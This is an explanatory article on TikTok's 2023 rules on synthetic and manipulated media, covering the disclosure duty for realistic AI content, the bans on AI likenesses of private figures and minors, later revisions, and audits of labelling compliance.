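# TikTok's 2023 rules on synthetic and manipulated media

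## The earlier deepfake rule and why TikTok replaced it

On 21 March 2023 the video app TikTok published a rewritten edition of its Community Guidelines, the rules on what users may post and what the company removes, restricts or labels. The new edition, which took effect on 21 April, replaced a single line about deepfakes with a section on "synthetic and manipulated media". Under the new section, users had to tell viewers when a realistic scene was AI-made. They could not post AI imitations of private individuals or anyone under 18, and could post those of public figures only within limits.

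TikTok, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance, hosts short videos and serves them in a personalised stream called the For You feed. In *Helping creators understand our rules with refreshed Community Guidelines*, TikTok's global head of product policy, de Bailliencourt (2023), put its audience at more than 150 million people in the United States and more than a billion worldwide. The Community Guidelines apply to all of them. Software and human moderators enforce the rules and can remove a video, show it only to adults, keep it out of the For You feed, or leave it up with a label or warning.

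In 2023, TikTok defined synthetic media as content that AI has created or modified. Manipulated media is material that someone has edited, spliced or combined, with or without AI, in a way that may mislead. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video, image or audio clip of a real person doing or saying something they didn't. It uses the person's likeness, meaning their recognisable appearance or voice. TikTok treats adults with a significant public role, such as politicians, business leaders and celebrities, as public figures, and all other adults as private figures. It never treats anyone under 18 as a public figure.

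### The "Digital Forgeries" line

TikTok added a rule aimed at deepfakes on 5 August 2020, three months before the US presidential election. In *Combating misinformation and election interference on TikTok*, Pappas (2020), who ran TikTok in the United States, presented it as one of several measures against content that might disrupt the vote. Pappas described a ban on synthetic or manipulated content that gave users a false picture of events "in a way that could cause harm". The aim was to protect users from "shallow or deep fakes". A shallow fake is a clip that someone has doctored with ordinary editing, for instance by slowing down a speech. Pappas acknowledged that the guidelines already covered such content broadly and said the update made the policy clearer. Members of the Content Advisory Council, a panel of outside experts that included deepfake specialists, gave input on the wording.

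An archived copy of TikTok's *Community Guidelines* (2022) shows the rule as it stood on 16 March 2023, five days before the rewrite. The rule was the last item in a list of harmful misinformation. It barred users from posting "Digital Forgeries", a term covering both synthetic and manipulated media, that "mislead users by distorting the truth of events and cause significant ..." to the person in the video, other people or society. Pappas's wording in 2020 had been "could cause harm". The later requirement is clear, but Pappas may have been paraphrasing, so the change could be smaller than it looks.

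A deepfake broke TikTok's earlier rule only if it misled people about events and also did significant harm. The harm test was demanding. TikTok defined significant harm as serious physical injury, illness or death, severe psychological trauma, large-scale property damage, or the undermining of public trust in institutions and processes such as elections. It explicitly excluded commercial and reputational harm.

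The earlier rule did not cover a clip that cloned a film star's voice to praise a face cream. Viewers might believe the clip and the star's reputation might suffer, but neither effect counted as significant harm. The rule also did not cover an embarrassing fake scene showing a private person's face, unless it caused severe trauma. A cruel deepfake with a caption admitting it was fake would probably have fallen outside the rule too, because it misled nobody.

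Other rules in the 2022 guidelines covered part of this gap. They banned bullying, scams, nudity in digitally created content, images altered to make a person look sexually suggestive, and accounts that deceptively posed as someone else. The guidelines had no rule specifically about AI imitation.

Until April 2023, a deepfake could mislead its whole audience without breaking TikTok's rule on deepfakes, because the archived text also required harm. Several news reports in March 2023 got this wrong. Popular Science's *TikTok is taking on the conspiracy theorists* quoted the rule with "or" in editorial brackets where TikTok had written "and", citing the technology site The Verge. The Express Tribune's *TikTok bans AI deep fakes of celebrity endorsements* (2023) took the same version from The Verge, and Hypebeast's *TikTok Bans Deepfakes of Private Figures* also presented the two conditions as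 alternatives. On that reading, the old rule would have already banned every misleading deepfake, harmful or not, and the rewrite would have added rather little.

### The March 2023 rewrite

The rewrite covered much more than synthetic media, though the announcement listed that subject first among the key changes. De Bailliencourt called the rewrite TikTok's most comprehensive update to date. TikTok regrouped its rules by topic, with a brief statement of what it does not allow followed by definitions and detail. It added "tribe" to the attributes protected by its hate speech rules, and said more about elections and the accounts of governments, politicians and parties.

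TikTok also published Community Principles for the first time, to explain how it makes moderation decisions. There were eight, according to Newsday's *TikTok updates content rulebook as pressure from West builds*, an Associated Press report. De Bailliencourt linked them to human rights and to balancing free expression with preventing harm. In a filing with California's attorney general for late 2025, TikTok still named the principles as a basis for its policies.

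De Bailliencourt said little about how the rules were drafted. TikTok had consulted more than 100 organisations around the world, as well as members of its community, and de Bailliencourt said their input had helped it "respond to new threats and potential harms". The announcement names only one of those organisations, the US Content Advisory Council. TikTok did not say which of the others had expertise in AI or what any of them advised, so outsiders cannot tell whether the consultation shaped the synthetic media section or only approved it. De Bailliencourt also promised moderators additional training "over the coming months", but the rules took effect after one month, so some of that training probably took place after they were in force.

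### The reasons TikTok gave

The best evidence of TikTok's aims is the short rationale that opens the new section of *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023), the chapter of the guidelines that also covers misinformation, elections and spam. TikTok welcomed the creativity that AI might unlock, but warned that AI can make it "more difficult to distinguish between fact and fiction", with risks for society and individuals. Further down, it said it was balancing the "expressive value" of synthetic media against the risk of harm to individuals.

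These reasons fit the 2023 rules fairly well. A label helps viewers tell fact from fiction, which explains the duty to disclose. It does much less for a person whose face or voice someone has borrowed, so the rules also include bans on likenesses. The creative value of AI explains why TikTok did not ban deepfakes entirely and still allowed, for example, a synthetic video of a celebrity doing a popular dance.

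TikTok later explained part of this reasoning in a reply to questions from US senator Mark Warner. TikTok (2024) said that AI content can confuse or mislead viewers who do not know its origin, and that some of it "may still be harmful" even with a proper label. This explanation agrees with what the drafters wrote, but it is weak evidence of what they had in mind, because TikTok wrote it a year later for a legislator who was asking about election safeguards.

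The concern for individuals is the larger departure from the earlier policy. In 2020 TikTok had presented its rule as protection against misinformation before an election, and the "Digital Forgeries" line stayed under misinformation until TikTok replaced it. In 2023 TikTok kept the harm test for misinformation in general, along with the exclusion of commercial and reputational harm, but moved synthetic media into its own section, where a realistic fake needed a label whether or not it did any harm. TikTok seems to have concluded that AI fakes needed different treatment from other false content.

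TikTok may also have had a practical reason, although it did not give one. A moderator looking at a clip can rarely tell whether it has caused severe trauma or weakened trust in an election, but can more easily judge whether it looks real, carries a label or shows a child. In Platformer's *What it's like to make policy at TikTok*, a 2022 interview, a former policy manager said that the company sometimes rewrote policies just because moderators were applying them inconsistently, and that the hardest part of the job was making a policy enforceable at scale. The manager had worked on advertising and creator payments and left in June 2022, so these comments are background on how TikTok worked, not evidence about the deepfake rule itself.

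### The Partnership on AI framework

Three weeks before the rewrite, TikTok backed a set of voluntary recommendations that also paired opportunity with risk. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies, news organisations, academic institutions and civil society groups, launched *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* on 27 February 2023. Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media* lists TikTok as one of ten launch partners, including Adobe, OpenAI and the BBC. Chris Roberts, TikTok's head of integrity and authenticity policy, wrote in the launch statement of "exciting creative opportunities as well as unique safety considerations". Meta joined in June, according to Axios' *Meta and Microsoft join AI standards group on "synthetic media"* (2023).

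The framework has separate advice for builders of AI tools, creators of synthetic media and distributors. Creators should disclose synthetic elements, especially when not knowing about them would change how people perceive the content. Platforms that host other people's posts should look for harmful synthetic media through technical methods, user reports and staff, and should respond promptly with labels, lower ranking or removal. They should also tell users what kinds of synthetic content they may post. TikTok's new section gave users a good deal more of this guidance than the old line, which offered very little.

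The Partnership on AI also listed harms that synthetic media can cause, including fraud, the deception of voters, bullying, and "defamation and reputational sabotage". TikTok's definition of significant harm had excluded the last of these. TikTok went further than the framework by banning AI imitations of private people outright. The Partnership asked creators to explain how they had obtained the subject's informed consent and made an exception for reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive uses, so TikTok's ban must have come from somewhere else.

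TikTok acknowledged the framework's influence, which the overlap between the two documents, published three weeks apart, would not prove on its own. Supporters of the framework have to submit case studies rather than undergo an audit. TikTok's case study appeared in March 2024. According to the summary in Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, the framework gave TikTok a set of references for how people could use synthetic media to cause harm. TikTok also responded to the framework's recommendations on disclosure. The stated goal was to leave room for creative expression with AI tools while preventing misuse.

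According to the same summary, TikTok had difficulty deciding where to draw the line for requiring disclosure. However, the case study combines two stages of the policy. The March 2023 rule depended on whether a scene looked realistic, while the labelling switch that TikTok gave creators later that year was for content that AI had wholly generated or significantly edited. These criteria differ, since a cartoon can be wholly AI-made and a realistic video can contain one small AI edit. The summary does not separate the reasoning behind the two.

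The exercise did not produce a settled answer either. *From Principles to Practices* (2024), Partnership on AI's review of eleven case studies, observed that some participants had described specific grey areas while others had only acknowledged the tension between expression and safety in broad terms. It did not sort the companies into these two groups, but it credited the video company Synthesia with actual examples, on sexual health and cryptocurrency. About TikTok, it reported only that the company had emphasised supporting creativity alongside harm mitigation. A clearer threshold for what counts as "synthetic enough" to need a label still had to be worked out.

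### The political setting

TikTok published the new rules on 21 March 2023, when it was under pressure from several governments. According to Popular Science, the Biden administration had warned TikTok's Chinese owners a few days earlier to sell their shares or face a ban. American, British and Dutch authorities had also been acting against the app's use on government devices. On 23 March, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, testified before the US House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had announced the date in advance.

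Much of the press connected these events. Gizmodo reported that TikTok changed the rules with a ban "on the table". MediaPost's *Ahead Of CEO Testimony, TikTok Updates Community Guidelines* called the Community Principles' appeal to human rights "a likely attempt to appeal to the US government". Social Media Today went furthest and saw a tilt towards protecting politicians, who would vote on a ban, though it considered the update good either way. None of these outlets cited a document or a source inside TikTok, and MediaPost was partly quoting Social Media Today, so their reports are weaker evidence of a connection than three independent reports would be.

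The suspicion about politicians also fits the text poorly. TikTok openly gave public figures less protection from AI imitation than private ones. Congress was hardly asking about deepfakes, either. The memo from the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "TikTok"* (2023) listed the subjects as data privacy, harmful content and child welfare. Chew (2023), in *Written Statement of Testimony*, began with the safety of minors, data privacy, platform security and national security. A ban on AI likenesses of children relates only slightly to two of those subjects, and it would have done nothing about the main complaint, which was Chinese ownership and access to American data.

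On the other hand, TikTok had good reason to publish a stricter rulebook just before its chief executive faced Congress. The former policy manager who spoke to Platformer said public policy and PR staff were among those who gave input before a policy could launch, so political considerations could routinely enter the process. The internal record would settle the matter, but TikTok has not published drafts, the date work on the section began, the alternatives it rejected or any count of deepfakes on the app. No drafter seems to have given an interview about the section.

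Politics may therefore explain the timing of the new rules better than their content. The Partnership on AI had spent all of 2022 on its framework, and TikTok endorsed it before the sale-or-ban warning of mid-March. Users were also posting more deepfakes. *TikTok bans deepfakes of nonpublic figures and fake endorsements in rule refresh*, in which Editor & Publisher carried the opening of The Verge's report, described them as "increasingly popular on the app in recent months". At the time, TikTok's only rule specifically for deepfakes covered only those that both deceived people and did significant harm.

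## The duty to disclose realistic AI content

The new section dropped both of those conditions for AI content that looked real. TikTok required users to clearly disclose any synthetic or manipulated media showing a realistic scene, meaning one with fake people, places or events that looked real. A sticker or caption such as "synthetic", "fake", "not real" or "altered" was enough.

### What the rule asked of users

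The guidelines did not specify who had to add the notice, but in April 2023 only the person posting could add it, because TikTok did not offer an AI label until September. The duty applied to the post regardless of who had made the material, and the wording included no exception for users who found a convincing AI clip elsewhere and uploaded it without knowing it was AI-generated.

TikTok listed undisclosed scenes as content that is not allowed, so the penalty was removal. Its misinformation rules had a middle tier for posts that stay up but do not appear in the For You feed. The synthetic media section had no such tier. On paper, a harmless AI landscape with no caption therefore faced removal, while an unverified rumour about an emergency was only kept out of the feed.

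The wording was also loose in several places. The summary allowed disclosure in a caption, but the list of banned content required scenes to be "prominently disclosed or labeled in the video". On TikTok, a caption usually means the text beneath a clip, and viewers may have to tap to read all of it. A creator who wrote "not real" at the end of a long description met the first requirement but perhaps not the second. TikTok later resolved this in creators' favour by continuing to accept captions.

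TikTok's definition of synthetic media covered anything that AI had "created or modified", with no minimum amount of AI, so it could include a video in which a phone camera had sharpened a face. The requirement that content show a fake person, place or event probably excluded a real holiday video with brighter colours. It was less clear whether it excluded a video of a real street from which someone had used AI to remove the parked cars.

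The summary asked users to disclose manipulated media as well as synthetic media, but a separate line banned material that someone had edited, spliced or combined in a way that might mislead people about real events. The ban made no exception for labelled clips, so a user who joined two halves of a speech and labelled the result "altered" had followed the summary but could still lose the video. TikTok did not say whether an honest label stopped an edit from being misleading. It also printed the same line under misinformation, where the general rule required significant harm, so it is unclear whether a misleading but harmless splice was banned.

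Suppose that in May 2023 a user posted a photorealistic AI image of a huge crowd at a rally that never took place, with no recognisable faces in it. Without a disclosure, the image would have broken the rule as soon as it was posted, even if the user meant it as a joke and every commenter recognised it as fake. Under the earlier rule, a moderator would probably have left it up.

The same image complied with the disclosure rule if it had a sticker across it reading "synthetic". The ban on misleading splices probably did not apply, since the user had generated the whole image and edited nothing. But a labelled image still had to follow TikTok's other rules. If the image showed an explosion in a city centre and the user presented it as breaking news, a moderator could remove it as misinformation that might cause panic, even if it had a small "altered" sticker in one corner.

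*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, by Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit AI Forensics, describes a real case of this kind. A YouTube channel specialising in AI explosions posted a clip of what looks like a nuclear explosion, with a clear disclosure. Someone then posted the clip on TikTok as real footage from Iran, without any disclosure, and it appeared among the top search results for #trump.

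### From captions to automatic labels

The 2023 rule depended on users declaring their own AI content. Self-disclosure works for creators who have no reason to hide their use of AI, but hardly at all for people who want to deceive. TikTok later introduced tools that made disclosure easier for willing creators, and then tried to label AI content without users' cooperation.

TikTok introduced the first tool, a switch that let creators label AI-generated content, on 19 September (*New labels for disclosing AI-generated content*, 2023). The label appeared below the username, at the bottom left of the video, according to TechNode (2023). TikTok chose the term "AI-generated" with help from David Rand of MIT, whose research had found that people in many countries understood it. None of the words TikTok had suggested in March mentioned AI, and one of them, "altered", could also describe an ordinary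 edit.

Creators could still use a sticker or caption instead. TikTok also began testing a second label that it planned to apply itself when it detected AI content. It added "AI" to the names of its own AI effects.

On 9 May 2024, TikTok began automatically labelling AI-generated content made outside the platform, using Content Credentials. These are metadata stored with an image or video that record how it was made or edited. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. If an uploaded file's credentials show that AI made it, TikTok can label it without asking the user. Goldman (2024), in *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe's Content Credentials*, suggested that this might slow the spread of deepfakes like the images of the singer Katy Perry at that year's Met Gala, which had just gone viral. Labelling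 could do this only if the tool that made the images wrote credentials and the credentials were still attached at upload.

AI-generated content often lacks the Content Credentials that TikTok needs to label it automatically. Some AI generators don't attach them, screenshots and screen recordings create new files without them, and many apps discard metadata when they process a file. TikTok's *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024) acknowledged that automatic labels might increase only gradually, since content "needs to have the Content Credentials metadata" before TikTok can identify it this way. The company expected to label more content as other platforms adopted the standard. How much TikTok could label automatically therefore depended on the companies that build AI generators, most of which it does not control.

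TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* lists other ways the company finds AI content: detection technology, alerts from fact-checkers and other experts, keyword searches and user reports. It does not give an error rate for any of them.

In November 2025, TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) described an invisible watermark that only TikTok can read and that should be harder for others to remove. TikTok planned to add it to content made with its own AI tools and to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials. The watermark should help TikTok recognise these files if they are uploaded again without their metadata, but it does not help with files that first arrived without credentials. TikTok also announced a test of a setting that lets users see less AI content in their feeds, which can only work on content that TikTok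 has recognised as AI.

The next changes came on 10 July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). TikTok said it would test better detection of accounts dedicated to AI spam about politics and current events, money or medicine, according to ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* (2026). The company also published a guide to AI content and joined the C2PA standard's steering committee.

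In November 2026 TikTok opened a public checking tool. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* that anyone can upload an image or video, even without an account, to see whether TikTok's own AI features generated or edited it. A negative result does not mean the file is genuine, because another company's generator may have produced it. TikTok also launched a tool that helps politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI content that uses their image without consent, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP.

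### How much AI content carries a label

TikTok said in May 2024 that more than 37 million creators had used the switch, and in November 2025 that its methods had helped label over 1.3 billion videos. By July 2026 TikTok put the total at over 3 billion, a figure that C2PA (2026) repeated when it welcomed TikTok to the committee.

These totals do not measure compliance, because TikTok has not said how many realistic AI videos users posted without a label. They also include labels the rule never required, since creators can use the switch on cartoons too. The total more than doubled in under eight months, which could mean better detection, more honest creators or more AI video.

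Estimating compliance requires identifying AI videos without relying on their labels, then counting how many are labelled. Stanusch and colleagues did this in June 2025. They set up new accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland and searched TikTok for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #history and #health, on two dates ten days apart. Two people independently judged each of the top 30 results without seeing its label or caption. About a quarter of the results contained AI imagery, and more than 80% of that was photorealistic.

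In the first round, 58% of the AI content had no label or other disclosure, and in the second, 41% had none. Stanusch and colleagues found only one label that TikTok had applied itself; creators had added all the others. Labels appeared on 53% of videos made entirely with AI but on only 17% of those that mixed AI and real footage, for which the 2023 wording gave creators the least guidance. When creators disclosed AI use in a caption or hashtag, viewers often had to expand the text to see the disclosure.

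Not every unlabelled video in this sample broke TikTok's rule. Some were not photorealistic, and others showed absurd scenes, such as politicians as toddlers, that few people would take for real. But even if every non-photorealistic video was unlabelled, roughly a fifth or more of the AI content in each round was photorealistic and had no label. The sample was small and covered only a few search terms, so the percentages are not estimates for TikTok as a whole.

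AI Forensics then looked at accounts that post almost nothing but AI content, often with much of the work automated. Its report *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) covers 354 of these accounts over one month and in 20 languages. Together they had published more than 43,000 posts, with 4.5 billion views. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) dates the study to August 2025 and gives the labelling results. Creators had labelled about 30% of the posts and disclosed AI in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%.

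That 1% is the most damaging figure in any of the audits. An account that posts AI videos all day should be much easier to recognise than a single doctored clip, and TikTok had been reading Content Credentials for more than a year. The detection tests it announced in July 2026 were at least aimed at such accounts.

A third study from 2025, Kuipers's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, examined videos with AI-related hashtags. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, 38% of those on TikTok had an AI label, mostly from creators. However, TikTok accepted disclosure in a post's description, so a clear AI hashtag may have satisfied the rule. The figure shows how often people used the label, but it is weak evidence of how often they broke the rule.

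The most recent audit found more AI labels, including many more applied by TikTok itself. At the end of August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube. They used 15 search terms linked to public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five about AI. On TikTok, 21% of the posts had an AI label, and creators had applied only 37% of those labels. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison with June 2025, but automatic labelling had clearly grown.

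The researchers then examined 500 of the posts by hand, 125 from each platform, and identified 75 deepfakes. They used the EU's definition, which includes realistic scenes of invented people and events and is therefore close to TikTok's "realistic scene". Of the 43 deepfakes from the risk-related searches, only 14 had an AI label, and only one mentioned AI in its caption. These numbers combine all four platforms, and the count for TikTok alone is too small for a reliable rate. The true share without a label may be higher, because the researchers counted a post as AI only when they saw clear signs of it and would have missed the most convincing fakes.

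They also tested automatic labelling. On 21 September 2026 they used ten AI tools to make realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, uploaded 17 files to TikTok and waited 24 hours. TikTok labelled ten. It missed two files from the company Luma, which contained no machine-readable sign of AI, and five of the 15 files that did contain such signs. Among those five were files from OpenAI, Adobe and Runway, whose tools add Content Credentials. Missing metadata therefore explains only part of the problem, because TikTok sometimes fails to act on metadata that is there.

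This was a small test from a single account. TikTok did better in it than in an earlier test by the publication Indicator, where it labelled about a third of the uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts and found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, where other platforms could read it.

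One other European project measures AI-generated misinformation on TikTok, but none of its five indicators covers labelling. For Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), researchers gathered about 3.3 million posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025. Fact-checkers then assessed 500 posts per platform and country, in a sample weighted towards widely viewed content. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that misinformation made up about 25% of the TikTok sample, up from about 20% in the first measurement. This is not a rate of missing labels, because an unlabelled AI video of an invented street party would break TikTok's disclosure rule without being harmful misinformation, and much misinformation involves no AI.

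### Labelling duties in EU law

TikTok's 2023 rule made disclosure a condition of using the app, and EU law now requires some disclosure too. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way, with four extra months for systems already on the market. If they comply, more of the files that reach TikTok will contain the signals it needs. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose this visibly, but, as Rijsbosch and colleagues point out, the Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, which may cover a large share of TikTok's users. TikTok's rule has no such exemption, so it is stricter for ordinary users than the Act.

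TikTok's duties as a platform come mainly from an older law, the Digital Services Act. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, and lists prominent labels on realistic fakes as one way to do so. It does not directly oblige TikTok to label every deepfake, but it requires platforms to enforce their own terms, including any labelling rules they set for users. TikTok therefore now has a legal duty in the EU to enforce its own disclosure rule.

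## The bans on using a real person's likeness

TikTok's 2023 rules banned some uses of a real person's likeness even when the creator clearly labelled the content as AI. Whether a use was allowed depended on who the person was and, for public figures, on what the content showed them doing.

### How the tests worked

TikTok wrote these bans as a single item in a list. To apply it, a moderator had to answer four questions in order:

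1. Has someone used AI to create or alter a real person's face or voice? If not, the likeness bans do not apply, although the disclosure duty may.
2. Is the person under 18? If so, the content breaks the rule.
3. Is the person an adult private figure? If so, the content breaks the rule.
4. If the person is an adult public figure, does the content use them for a political or commercial endorsement, or break any other TikTok rule? If so, it is not allowed. Otherwise it can stay up, with a disclosure if it shows a realistic scene.

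TikTok's 2023 rules banned AI clips that used a private figure's likeness, so a clip of a schoolteacher dancing broke the rules even if it was harmless and affectionate. The same clip of a pop star was allowed, because TikTok's two examples of permitted uses were a celebrity doing a dance and a historical figure in a history lesson. If the pop star also recommended a soft drink, the clip broke the rules because it was a commercial endorsement.

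A famous 16-year-old singer had the same protection as any other child, so even a synthetic video of the singer dancing was banned. TikTok did not explain how this rule fitted with its example of a historical figure in a history lesson when the figure had died as a child, as Anne Frank did at 15.

Labelling a banned likeness did not make it acceptable. The 2023 list had no exception for labelled content, and in a July 2024 copy of a help page, TikTok said that banned likenesses "aren't allowed, even if disclosed with the AI-generated content label". The same sentence covered real and fictional people. TikTok almost certainly did not mean this literally, because if an invented person counts as a private figure, the ban would cover nearly every AI-generated human, and elsewhere on the page TikTok told creators to label such content.

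### Private figures and consent

The 2023 ban covered the likeness of "any real private figure" and had no written exception for consent. Read literally, it applied to a creator who made an AI double of herself, a couple who asked a friend to animate their wedding photo, and someone who narrated videos with a clone of the voice they had lost.

Read literally, the likeness ban went further still, because unlike the disclosure duty, it was not limited to realistic scenes. A private user who turned a selfie into an anime portrait with AI would have broken it. TikTok offered its own AI effects, so it presumably never intended to enforce the ban this way.

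Leaving consent out of the rules is defensible because moderators can't tell from a video whether the person shown consented, and someone who posts a fake of a former partner can claim to have permission. With a flat ban, moderators don't have to investigate. But the ban only works if moderators quietly ignore the harmless cases, and then creators can't tell from the rules what they may post.

### Public figures

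An adult's protection depended almost entirely on whether they were a public or private figure, a distinction TikTok defined loosely. The phrase "a significant public role" left it unclear whether a village councillor, the owner of a small restaurant chain, or a bystander whose reaction in someone else's video had gone viral was a public figure. TikTok did not set a follower threshold or explain whether a person who was famous for a week became private again. A moderator who treated the viral bystander as a public figure would have removed nearly all of their protection.

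The ban on endorsements was new. It covered a cloned film star praising a face cream, which the "Digital Forgeries" rule had not covered, and it did not require deception or harm. This made it simple to apply but very broad. It had no exception for obvious joke endorsements or for celebrities who had licensed an AI double to an advertiser.

The clause about breaking "any other policy" added no new prohibition, since TikTok could already remove hate speech, sexual exploitation and serious harassment whether or not AI was involved. At most, it reminded users and moderators that those policies also applied to synthetic videos.

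This left a gap for false clips that did not endorse anything. Suppose that in 2023 a user posted an AI video of a finance minister confessing to taking bribes, with a "synthetic" sticker. The minister was a public figure, and a confession is not an endorsement. The misinformation rule required significant harm and did not count damage to a reputation as such harm. The clip could stay up unless a moderator judged it to be serious harassment or election misinformation. TikTok had said it did not want people "to be misled about political or financial issues", but the endorsement ban covered only part of that problem.

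TikTok's only apparent reason for giving public figures "more latitude" was the expressive value of synthetic media, and the company did not want anyone to use that latitude for abuse.

The best argument for this latitude with public figures is satire. People have long mocked the powerful, and satirists can rarely get their targets' permission. Public figures can also answer a fake in front of a large audience, which a schoolteacher can't. But a fake of a public figure can mislead far more people, and the many recordings of politicians and celebrities make them easy to imitate. The satire argument is also stronger for a head of government than for an actor, although TikTok treated them alike.

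Some latitude seems right, but TikTok put the limit in an odd place. Realistic fake confessions could do voters a lot of harm, and banning them restricts satirists only a little. TikTok moved the limit a year later.

### How the wording changed

TikTok has since rewritten these rules, and permission became relevant to private figures in the first rewrite, which took effect on 17 May 2024.

| Person shown | April 2023 | May 2024 | September 2025 |
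|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | No AI likeness | No AI likeness, and no realistic AI-made person who appears to be under 18 | No likeness without consent, plus bans on sexualised content |
| Adult private figure | No AI likeness | No likeness if TikTok learns that the person did not give permission | No likeness without consent |
| Adult public figure | No endorsements and no breach of another rule | No misleading content with false endorsements, false opinions on public issues, crime or degradation | Largely the same as in 2024 |

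In its summary, TikTok (2024) banned the likeness of adult private figures "used without their permission" and gave privacy as the reason. Its detailed list applied the ban only "if we become aware" that permission was missing. This solved the problem of the creator's own AI double, but it also meant that a fake of a private person could stay up until someone told TikTok that the person had not agreed, and the person might never see the fake. The help page still had the old unconditional ban two months later, so creators could find two different rules.

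The 2024 text closed much of the gap in protection for public figures. TikTok banned misleading content that falsely showed them committing crimes, being degraded or harassed, or taking a position on a political issue, a product or a matter of public importance. A fake confession by a public figure now broke the rules even if it was labeled. The ban also covered misleading edits made without AI.

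The endorsement ban narrowed to content that was false and misleading, so an AI advertisement that a celebrity had really approved no longer clearly broke it. TikTok also permitted "a spoof about a politician", and TikTok's *Enforcement* (2024) allowed exceptions for satirical and artistic content that would otherwise break the rules. Moderators now had to decide whether content showing a politician saying something absurd was a spoof or misrepresented the politician's views, which is harder than deciding whether the politician was endorsing something.

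The next version, which took effect on 13 September 2025, bans "using the likeness of private figures without consent" and no longer mentions whether TikTok is aware of the problem. The full text is attached to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026).

The 2025 version also seems to have loosened the rule on children. In 2024 the permission test applied only to adults. In 2025 TikTok dropped the word "adult" from the ban, and the AI section no longer had a separate ban on likenesses of people under 18, who were still defined as private figures. Taken literally, the 2025 text permits an AI likeness of a child with consent, but it doesn't specify whether the child or a parent must give it. TikTok kept separate bans on sexualised depictions and on accounts focused on AI images of young people in sexualised poses or clothing suited to adults. The change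 may just be a by-product of shorter wording, but the 2023 text was stricter and clearer about children.

The detailed list in TikTok's 2025 guidelines still bans false endorsements, meaning content in which public figures support products they "haven't actually addressed". BusinessGhana noticed in *TikTok's new guidelines add subtle changes* that the 2025 summary no longer mentioned endorsements, and wondered whether TikTok was preparing to allow AI endorsements that celebrities had approved, though these had arguably been acceptable since 2024. TikTok's separate policy for paid advertisements, *Misleading and false content* (2025), similarly bans the misuse of a public figure's likeness without permission, particularly in misleading contexts.

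The 2025 text also added a middle tier that the 2023 rules lacked. TikTok keeps realistic content out of the For You feed if it might be AI-made or heavily edited, though TikTok has not confirmed this, and it could harm a private figure or mislead people about a matter of public importance.

TikTok's current guidelines date from 24 September 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to platforms' terms, quotes their one-sentence summary of the AI rules in *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*. The summary says the guidelines ban AI content that "misleads about matters of public importance or that harms individuals", nearly the same words as in 2025. The changes ConductAtlas describes concern regulated goods and the businesses that may sell them. This suggests the likeness rules carried over, but the summary is too short to show whether the consent wording survived.

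American users have had separate terms of service since January 2026, when a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the US platform. *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations* (Duong and Naidu, 2026) lists the documents that received a dedicated US version, and the Community Guidelines are not among them. The joint venture also submitted the September 2025 guidelines to California as its own on 1 April 2026. Americans therefore had the same likeness rules as everyone else at that point. The filing predates the September 2026 edition, so it does not show whether the texts still match.

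### Enforcement

Some of the most popular voice clones on TikTok probably did not break the likeness rule. A September 2023 article from The Verge, copied in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Tiktok ai generated content label effects filters*, described fairly convincing fake songs by the rapper Drake and clips of a fake Taylor Swift giving pep talks, which had drawn millions of views. Both singers are public figures, and neither a song nor a pep talk is normally an endorsement, so such clips could stay up if they carried a clear disclosure and broke no other rule, such as the one on copyright. The article did not report any response from TikTok.

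TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos that spread falsehoods about trade, according to the headline of a CTV News report that CP24 links to. CP24 also links to another report, about a network of deepfake videos spreading false information about the US trade war. The removal shows that TikTok acts on political deepfakes at least sometimes. It is weaker evidence that TikTok enforces its likeness rules, since false claims about trade might also break the misinformation rule.

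TikTok's account of its moderation suggests that the hardest likeness violations to catch are new voice clones and AI videos of private people made without their consent. In the California filing, TikTok describes a bank of audio clips and software that finds copies or altered versions of sounds already found to break the rules. This should help when someone uploads a known voice clone again, but not when a new one first appears. Software removes content automatically only when a violation is clear-cut, as with nudity. It is rarely clear whether a private person agreed to appear in an AI video, because the file may not show it.

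The filing also states that over 96% of the content TikTok's automated technology removed in 2024 had not yet been viewed. That figure covers every kind of violation and leaves out whatever the software missed, so it does not measure how well TikTok enforces its likeness bans.

### The likeness detection tool

In 2026 TikTok began an opt-in test of a tool to help some American creators find fakes of themselves, as Priyadarshini (2026) reported on 17 July in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*. According to Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube’s Playbook on Deepfakes*, creators first had to prove their identity to an outside company, Jumio, with an ID check and a live selfie scan. The tool then searched TikTok for AI content that used their likeness without consent.

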